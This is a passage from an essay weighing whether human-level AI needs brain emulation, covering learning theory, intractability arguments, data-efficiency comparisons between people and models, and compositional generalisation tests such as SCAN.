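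This would be a serious problem if real tasks were a random sample of all possible rules. But most possible rules are noise, with no description shorter than a list of the answers to every input. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all long sequences need a program about as long as themselves. The paper argues that real problems, by contrast, share a lot of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure. A learner with these biases does worse on some other rules, but people rarely need those.

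### How many examples are enough

A standard formula shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose a learner considers a set of candidate rules, H, that includes the true one, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. The examples and the later test cases are independent random draws from the same source. The learner has enough examples if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of rules in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user will accept an error rate of up to ε (epsilon) on new cases, and a risk of up to δ (delta) that the examples drawn will be misleading and lead to a rule with an error rate above ε.

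The formula follows from counting the bad rules, those with an error rate above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

Take inputs of 20 bits, of which there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A learner that assumes nothing has to allow every yes/no rule. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2^1,048,576 rules:

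m ≥ (1,048,576 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 7.3 million

That is about seven times the number of possible inputs. The formula gives a number that is certainly enough, though fewer might do. But this learner can only guess at inputs it hasn't seen. If all inputs are equally likely, it typically has to see about 80% of them to reach a 10% error rate, so it has mostly memorised the answers.

Now suppose the learner allows only "and" rules, such as "yes if bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". An "and" rule can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ of them, about 3.5 billion:

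m ≥ (20 × ln 3 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 250

The learner now needs about one example for every 4,000 possible inputs. But this works only if the true rule is an "and" rule. If the right answer is yes whenever the input has an odd number of ones, no "and" rule does noticeably better than guessing, and extra examples don't help.

So a learner needs assumptions that suit its task, and it is an open question whether only the brain can supply them. Evolution has built some into animals' wiring, as Zador stresses, but engineers can also look for them by studying the task, trying different designs, or training a network on related tasks first. Even a general assumption can help a great deal. If a learner assumes only that some program of at most a million bits gives the right answers, there are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs to consider, so about 7 million examples are enough by the formula, even if each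 input is thousands of bits long.

However, the formula covers only the number of examples, not the time a computer would take to find a program that fits them. No computer could try 2^1,000,000 programs one by one.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem about the search for a program with human-like intelligence. The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

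Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If people might do two of eight possible things in some situation, chance is 25%. The method for finding the program can have a small probability of success, and the program's margin over chance can also be small, as long as neither shrinks too fast as situations become more complex.

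Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. For 100-bit situations, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. They call the task NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

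The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.
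3. Give the puzzle's examples to the learning method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
5. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does. This would be right with high probability, so it would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

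The group infers that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They extend this conclusion to systems meant to reproduce a single human capacity, such as language. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by modelling the mind piece by piece, because combining the pieces would be intractable.

The low bar makes the theorem sound very strong, but it also makes it hard to reconcile with what language models do. They predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in passages thousands of words long. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that intractability concerns how fast the difficulty grows with length, so success at one length doesn't refute it. But then the theorem alone can't show that systems must fail at the lengths people deal with.

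### Human behaviour has structure

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a fast program can generate. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, and this would not be a contradiction. The proof does work if the method has to learn from every such source, but then it shows only that some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn quickly, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

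To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about a well-known puzzle, which asks whether each statement in a set can be labelled true or false so that every condition on a list is met. The puzzle is hard in general but easy when each condition mentions only two statements, so proving that it is hard in general doesn't prove that it is hard for a particular list. Human behaviour is a particular case with a lot of structure, since a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess and most sentences follow a grammar.

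Van Rooij and colleagues do place one limit on the examples. A fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this limit still allows strings that no person would likely write. It also allows labels from a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that is extremely hard to reverse.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can do such scrambling with pen and paper, so no machine can learn all of human behaviour. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the training data includes the person's written steps. If the data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, nobody could predict the result, so a machine's failure to do so would be uninteresting. A successful repair would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the learner's inductive bias. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown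 that human behaviour is learnable.

Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, adds that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Dr Ingenia can choose a particular type of program, such as a neural network, but can't count on the examples having any structure that suits it. Real engineers can count on such structure, so for them the theorem implies roughly what the no-free-lunch theorem did, that they need assumptions that fit the task. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still relies on the theorem to argue that AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition.

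### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like adults in about twenty years, and evolution produced human behaviour without any examples of it. If the theorem ruled out either, it would be wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues don't address the case of children, and they mention evolution only in passing, citing earlier work that uses similar mathematics to test claims about what can evolve.

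A defender of the theorem could reply that neither a child nor evolution faces Dr Ingenia's task, which is to match existing human behaviour using only examples of it. A child is born with a human brain, so it doesn't have to search through every program of a given length. Evolution didn't have to match a target, because whatever behaviour it produced in humans became human behaviour.

But this defence gives engineers two ways round the theorem. If children succeed because of what is built into them, engineers could try to build in something equally useful, and the theorem doesn't show that only a brain can have it. Engineers also don't need to match human behaviour to build AGI. AlphaZero became very good at chess without imitating human games, and a system that learns from the results of its own actions isn't attempting Dr Ingenia's task.

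### Minds as systems that nobody can model

The most sweeping argument would rule out AGI by any method. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that no program can reproduce human dialogue because nobody can model it mathematically. AGI would have to reproduce it, so they conclude that AGI is impossible. Language models have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) count such systems as partial models and maintain that nobody can model the mind as a whole.

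Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on what they call complex systems, such as a person in a social environment. These systems evolve, stay far from equilibrium and depend on context. Their parts all affect one another, and they have no stable set of possible states. Computers can run only algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partially, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

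The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the long-run average for a single case equals the average over all cases. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round, a coin toss multiplies a gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Over all gamblers, the average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90, an average factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round. Over time, almost every gambler's money shrinks towards nothing, even though the average over all of them grows.

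Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is never ergodic, so training data can't represent the cases a machine will meet later. The guarantee given by the formula for the number of examples does depend on the training data and the later cases coming from the same source. But a method can work without a guarantee, and only tests can show how well trained systems handle unfamiliar cases.

A process that isn't ergodic can also be easy to model. Peters's gamble, for example, can be modelled with one line of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But then something other than the lack of ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

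The human brain is also a problem for their argument. They accept that it is entirely physical and say that it responds well to new situations without preparation. So at least one physical system copes with a changing world without being given an adequate mathematical model of that world, and they haven't shown that a machine would need one.

Their argument applies just as much to brain emulation. Some of their opponents appeal to a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three replies:

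- The principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and couldn't predict an open environment.

A copied brain would need to predict the world only as well as the original person did, so the last reply sets too high a standard. The point about particles is an objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but Sandberg and Bostrom propose to record cells and connections, on the hypothesis that finer detail doesn't matter. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence needs the whole system to work, since even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair it. The effects of intoxication show that a brain's chemistry affects thought, but they don't show that a model has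 to follow every particle. If Landgrebe and Smith are right despite these objections, a copied brain would fail for the same reason as a trained network.

### Whether any of this favours copying the brain

If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues held for human behaviour, it would support copying the brain more strongly than the other arguments do. Dr Ingenia has only examples of what people do, while a scan would record the cells and connections that produce the behaviour. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a related proof by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues that inferring cognitive processes from behaviour is intractable even with perfect data, and in some cases impossible for any computer. If both results applied to real people, researchers would have a strong reason to look inside the brain.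 But van Rooij and colleagues don't recommend copying it, and they doubt that engineers can plausibly remake human cognition at all.

Copying a brain also involves learning from examples. To model a type of cell, researchers record its input and output signals and fit a model that predicts the output from the input. Nothing in the theorem's proof distinguishes cells from people, so a defender of emulation would have to argue that real cells behave in a structured way that a suitable model can capture, as Guerzhoy does about human behaviour. Cells may well be easier to learn than people, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

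The no-free-lunch theorem gives emulation a smaller advantage, because a faithful copy would include all the brain's useful assumptions, even if nobody had identified them. The size of that advantage depends on how much better those assumptions are than the ones engineers already build into machines.

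## How much more data machines need than people

Sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is one way to judge the brain's built-in assumptions. If a brain becomes generally intelligent on a hundred-thousandth of the data a network gets, it may contain something that engineers have to copy. But the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as data.

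### Counting the words

Dwarkesh Patel makes the simplest comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years, with fifteen waking hours a day, that comes to

2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 200 million words

Research on child language gives similar or somewhat lower figures. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that children encounter about 50 million words by the age of five, which at the same pace would be 180 million by eighteen. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear only a few million words a year from the adults around them, though that leaves out what they will later read.

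Developers count their data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word is usually one or two tokens, so the difference between counting tokens and counting words hardly matters here. The table compares three published totals with Patel's 200 million.

| Model | Training data, in tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
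| Alibaba's Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Patel thinks the leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the gap between them and people "close to a million fold". A gap that large would require about 200 trillion tokens, which is at the upper end of his range.

None of these ratios strictly measures sample efficiency, because that requires comparing learners at the same level of skill. Llama 3 was trained on text in many languages, on subjects such as law, chemistry and programming, and it can recall more facts than any person. Training a model to match only a five-year-old's grammar would take far less text. But Llama 3 can't do everything an eighteen-year-old can, so the true ratio for some skills may be higher than 75,000.

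### Counting sight and sound

A child also learns from looking, listening and touching. Measurements of animal retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so suppose it adds 20%. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of twelve:

10⁷ × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At about four bits of information per token, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has had fifteen times as much data as the model. But Patel estimates that a person's senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, the model has had 400 times as much data as the person.

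The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, gives the example of someone staring at a computer screen. The retina keeps sending millions of bits a second, but hardly any of them carry new information.

Patel and Branwen also point out that blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes makes the same argument and estimates that sight accounts for more than 99% of the data the senses deliver. If the quantity of this data explained human intelligence, people born blind would be at an enormous disadvantage. The senses may still matter, though, because a blind child lifts heavy things, bumps into tables and hands toys to other people, and a little experience of this kind may teach as much as a great deal of text.

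### Thirty hours of driving lessons

Patel and others also compare the data needed to learn one new skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours of lessons. By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with its self-driving software. The table converts those miles to hours, assuming 30 miles an hour, and compares them with the lessons alone and with the roughly 88,000 hours a sixteen-year-old has spent awake.

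| Fleet | Hours driven | Multiple of 30 hours of lessons | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 | 76 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million | 3,800 |

Patel says the companies needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of life. Tesla's miles fit that claim, but Waymo's road miles don't. Miles driven are also an imperfect measure of training data, because neither company necessarily trains on every mile and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

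In June 2026 a critic of such comparisons argued that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection. Before the first driving lesson, a teenager can already recognise a cyclist and guess that a child may be following a ball into the road. The lessons only adapt nearly two decades of learning to a new task. The self-driving car's network is also small, because it has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion weights at four bits each, and a brain has thousands of times more synapses than that. Small networks generally need more data than large ones to reach the same level of performance.

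Byrnes agreed that it's unfair to compare the lessons alone with Waymo's data, but replied that the brain still does better in a fair comparison, because no existing algorithm can spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he thinks, somebody would have used it, since it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The critic gave a 60% chance that about two years of varied driving, still hundreds of times more than 30 hours, would be enough for a greatly enlarged version of a known game-playing method to learn to drive as well as a person.

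They also disagreed about how to count practice inside the learner. A program can learn a game's rules from real play and then practise in its own simulation, which makes it look very efficient with real data. Byrnes objects that this doesn't make the program more efficient in a comparison with people. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the other 40 million "in its head", he would still count all 40 million. People mostly stop attending to the world while they replay a memory, so mental practice takes time away from new experience.

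Byrnes and the critic both accept that current methods lack something. Byrnes expects it to be a substantially different learning algorithm that needs less data and much less computing. The critic expects it to be a combination of mostly familiar methods, such as learned simulations and larger networks, which would save data by using more computing. Neither proposal requires copying a brain, though Byrnes expects engineers to arrive at the algorithm that the cortex uses.

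### How much a larger network would save

If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain is a far larger network than any that companies have trained. Perhaps its size alone explains why it needs so little data. Patel tests this idea with a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained hundreds of language models of different sizes in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

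error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and E is the part of that error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. A larger network reduces only the middle term, and more data reduces only the last.

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computing between N and D in the best way. The two terms then satisfy α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. Now let the network become infinitely large. The middle term vanishes, so the data term can grow by the same amount without making the total error any worse. The developer can therefore manage with less data, by a factor of

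(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. A later correction to the constants makes it about 7, and Patel rounds it to 10. Any of these would close only a tiny part of a 75,000-fold gap. The factor is larger for models that developers keep small so that they are cheap to run. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, it is about 55 with the original constants.

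This is good evidence against simply enlarging today's networks and training them in the usual way. It's weaker evidence about people, because equal error at predicting tokens doesn't mean equal skill. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are much better at most other things. He also proposes that very large networks would generalise more like people if developers trained them on small, varied collections of text in unusually large steps. The formula describes ordinary training, so it can't rule this out, but he presents the idea as speculation and nobody has yet shown that it works.

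### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests what a network can learn from about as much language as a person learns from. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps both limits for English.

The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys on the table are old" and "The keys on the table is old". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The paid volunteers whose answers serve as the human standard scored close to 90% individually. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best BabyLM model they reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100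 million, so a model can learn most ordinary grammar without trillions of words.

However, that result overstates how well the model learns from limited data, in two ways. The early contests let entrants repeat the text as often as they liked, while a child hears most sentences once. Entrants could also choose their own text. GPT-BERT's training text had only as many words as a child hears, but a third of it came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model that had trained on far more text.

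The models also do much worse on rare constructions that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the second "is" and gets "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner that moved the first "is" would get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Many simple sentences contain only one "is", so they fit both rules. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words score barely above chance on forming questions like these. They also found that networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They infer that networks and children learn language differently, but they don't conclude that children must be born with a grammar.

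Recent contests haven't closed the gap. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. For *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under this limit as a baseline. With 100 million words, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry averaged 58.4. With 10 million words, the best entry beat GPT-BERT by one point. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the best English BLiMP score in that year's new multilingual category was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words.

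An AI system that runs its own research designed the model that led the 10-million-word category in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built that system, list the leading entries' scores in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The entries scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test, and 36% to 41% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5%. So models trained on this little text learn a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about how objects behave.

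### One child's view

A model might learn more about objects if it could see them. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and about two years. The recordings covered roughly 1% of the child's waking hours and provided about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

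Their system had one network for images and another for speech. Each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If the word "ball" often accompanied frames showing a ball, the lists for the word and the object gradually came to match. Nobody gave the system rules for learning words, such as that words name objects.

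To test the system, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures from the child's video, and counted how often it chose the right picture. Over 22 words it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, its score fell to about 35%. So a simple network can begin to connect words with things from a small part of one childhood. But the test covered mostly names for visible things, and matching "ball" to a picture is much easier than learning what balls do. Adults had also already turned the sounds into written words, which a baby has to do alone.

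### Games that hide what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of how quickly people learn comes from what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, they asked people to play a simple platform game without instructions. Most players can guess that they control the figure that looks like a person, that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous. The group then changed the game's appearance but not its rules. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, made ladders blend into the background or turned the whole screen on its side.

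People normally finished the game in under two minutes. When Dubey and colleagues hid most of the cues about objects at the same time, people took more than twenty minutes. They moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising what worked.

On a smaller game, people took about 3,000 actions to finish the normal version and about 6,500 to finish a disguised one. A reinforcement learning program took about 4 million on either version, so the disguise cut the gap from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Prior knowledge therefore matters a great deal, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the remaining gap comes from a better learning method, because even in the disguised game people still knew how to search a space and expected objects to keep existing.

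Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) approached the question from the other side, by giving a program some of this knowledge. Their program in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* starts with the ideas that a game contains objects of various kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that touching an object can have an effect. When it enters a new game, it proceeds roughly as follows:

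1. Guess rules that would explain what has happened so far, such as "touching a red square ends the game".
2. Approach the objects whose effects it doesn't yet know.
3. Use the current rules to simulate possible moves and choose a promising plan.
4. Revise the rules whenever the game does something unexpected.

The program learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people do, often within minutes. This supports the argument by Brenden Lake and colleagues that machines need an early grasp of objects and goals. But people wrote those ideas into the program and gave it a list of objects, so it didn't have to find them among the pixels. The same ideas would be much harder to write down for a kitchen or a courtroom. They also came from studying how people think, without examining the brain itself.

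Networks with fewer built-in ideas have also come to need less data. DeepMind's early Atari network played each game for about 38 days. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave its program the equivalent of about two hours, roughly 450 times less. The program learned to predict the results of its moves, used those predictions to plan, and went back over old experience as it improved. It beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. In Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to search for clues, it scored 100, while a person scored about 70,000. Engineers therefore greatly reduced the data needed without copying a brain, but mostly in games that gave the program frequent feedback.

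### Learning from a single page

Someone could show a language model what a new symbol means by writing "3 ◊ 4 = 11, 2 ◊ 5 = 9, 6 ◊ 1 =". A capable model may work out that ◊ means "multiply, then subtract one" and answer 5. In this process, called in-context learning, the examples affect the temporary numbers that the network calculates while it processes the text, but they don't change its weights.

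Researchers have worked out one simple part of how this happens. Some components of a transformer find where the current token last appeared in the text and predict whatever followed it. If "Zorvex Ltd" has appeared in a document, these components make "Ltd" more likely after the next "Zorvex", even if the name never occurred in training. Networks with more layers can combine such steps to continue patterns as well as exact words.

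In-context learning seems much fairer to compare with how an adult learns, because both the person and the model have years of learning, or the equivalent, behind them when they read a page of instructions. Branwen thinks networks learn about as efficiently as people in several narrow comparisons of this kind, such as learning an unfamiliar language from a book. Patel's ratio of a million then reflects how much more data a model needs for its general training, but is little guide to how quickly it learns something new afterwards.

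But a model has to develop the ability to learn in context first. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by giving them instructions and examples, but found that the models had read too little to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier work in which the copying components appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. Even if in-context learning is the fair comparison, models still need much more text than people to reach that point.

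What a model learns in context also disappears when the conversation ends, unless somebody stores the text and supplies it again. This seriously limits in-context learning for skills that take a person months to learn. Patel points out that developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes for a single professional skill. During training, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. Developers would hardly pay for all this if giving the model a good textbook worked as well. In-context learning comes close to human efficiency on short tasks, but it doesn't yet replace the slower learning that changes the weights.

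### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use less data, because collecting new text from the internet has usually been cheaper than getting models to learn more from old text. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models could learn more from the same text. Even repeating a collection up to four times in training works almost as well as replacing the repeats with new text.

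*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that finds pairs of documents on related subjects, trains a model to write the second from the first, and uses that model to produce new documents. Adding these to the training text provided up to about 60% of the benefit of having twenty times as much original text. The method doesn't need a more advanced model as a teacher, although it uses a separate model to find related documents.

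Some useful training data doesn't come from people. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on sequences of coloured grids. In each sequence, a hidden rule determined every square's next colour from the colours around it, and the network had to work out the rule to predict what came next. After training on 160 million tokens of these grids, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the grids helped more than training first on web text, even when there was ten times as much web text. The grids contain no facts or words, so the network must have acquired general habits, such as looking for a rule and applying it. These habits gave it a better inductive bias, which engineers produced without copying one from a brain.

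These savings are small compared with a ratio of 75,000, and nobody has shown that they multiply when developers combine them. Achieving them also usually takes more computing for each piece of real data.

### When the gap matters

Patel uses the example of a student to explain why inefficient learning matters less for machines. A student who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never finish, but a company can train a model on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and then run as many copies as it likes. If a skill costs a billion dollars to teach but millions of people use it, the company may still make a profit.

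Poor sample efficiency is therefore an obstacle to AGI only where a machine can't get enough data. Companies can buy examples of common office work, and they can generate data for mathematics and programming because a computer can check many of the answers. But a model has to find correct solutions at least occasionally before training can make such solutions more likely. Machines can gather data for some physical skills by acting, as Waymo's cars do, but even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't yet produced robots that can do complicated, open-ended work.

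Data is hardest to get where practice is slow, private or unrepeatable. Nobody can run the same company for a decade ten thousand times to find out which strategy works best. A lawyer may face a kind of dispute that has arisen only twice, and a new employee has to learn the habits of one office from a few weeks of experience. People don't always do these things well, but they often manage with very little evidence, and an AGI would have to do the same.

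Patel reports that AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers make machines learn more efficiently. The plan relies on inefficient learners to invent an efficient one. These learners may get enough practice at AI research more easily than at running a company, because much of the research happens on computers, where a machine can run an experiment and measure the result. But large experiments are still slow and expensive, and a score can't always show whether an idea will be useful.

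The brain proves that a physical system can learn from much less data, though its method may not be the best one for a computer. Researchers have proposed learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but Branwen observes that none has clearly outperformed backpropagation. A faithful emulation would learn as efficiently as a person, so copying the brain would have an advantage where data is scarce. But *EfficientZero V2* reduced the practice needed for Atari games by planning and reusing old experience, and the program of Tsividis and colleagues did so by using ideas about objects and goals. Engineers can keep looking for more efficient methods like these without scanning a brain.

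## Whether learned systems handle what they were not trained on

A learner with little data depends on generalisation, which means doing well on cases that were not in its training data. These cases can be unfamiliar in different ways. For an AI system used as a firm's office assistant, an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier is a new case of a familiar kind, while planning the firm's move to another city may be a new kind of task. The assistant also has to keep learning after its developer has finished training it. If it learns in its first week that one supplier always bills twice, it should still be able to use that information a year later. Trained networks now handle new cases of familiar kinds well and have improved very quickly at new kinds of task, but they still learn little that lasts once people are using them.

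### Understanding "jump twice"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could handle new cases as people do. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and called this systematicity. Memorising a phrase book doesn't produce it, because a tourist can learn one of those sentences without knowing how to say the other.

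Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Anyone who has the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl", and a rule for combining them, can think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. The networks of the 1980s learned which outputs tended to go with which inputs, and their design did not guarantee that a network able to handle one of these sentences could handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind can't be such a network, though they allowed that a network might serve as the hardware for a system that manipulates symbols. If they were right, and AGI needs systematicity, engineers would have to find a way to supply that symbol system.

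Thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment. They wrote a small language called SCAN, whose 20,910 commands tell an imaginary agent how to move. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, to translate commands into actions. They then tested the networks on commands held back from training, and the results depended heavily on which commands they had held back.

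| Commands held back for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks had seen "jump" only on its own, but had seen "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" also knows "jump twice". The networks did much better with "turn left" because they had seen the action of turning left combined with others, in commands such as "walk left". When Lake and Baroni added 32 combinations with "jump" to the training examples, the score rose to 88.4%. So the network could learn the pattern, but it needed dozens of examples that a person would not need. Even a network that did well on "turn left" got "jump right and turn left" wrong,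 although it got "jump right and turn left twice" right.

Researchers have since improved on these results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, which made the low scores harder to interpret. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes an early improvement that borrowed from neuroscience. Its network processes word order separately from word meaning, much as the brain seems to have separate systems for grammar and meaning, and it did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. This would have been good evidence for the principles claim if no other approach had worked.

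But something else did work. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer and changed only what it practised. Training went through 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up language:

1. Invent a language at random. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times".
2. Show the network some phrases in the language with their meanings.
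3. Ask for the meaning of a phrase that combines the words in a new way.
4. Adjust the weights towards the right answer, then move on to another language.

Every word changed meaning from one task to the next, so the network could do well only by learning to work out a language from a few examples. Lake and Baroni similarly reshuffled the meanings of the existing words in SCAN. This training cut the error rate on "jump" to 0.22%, from 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

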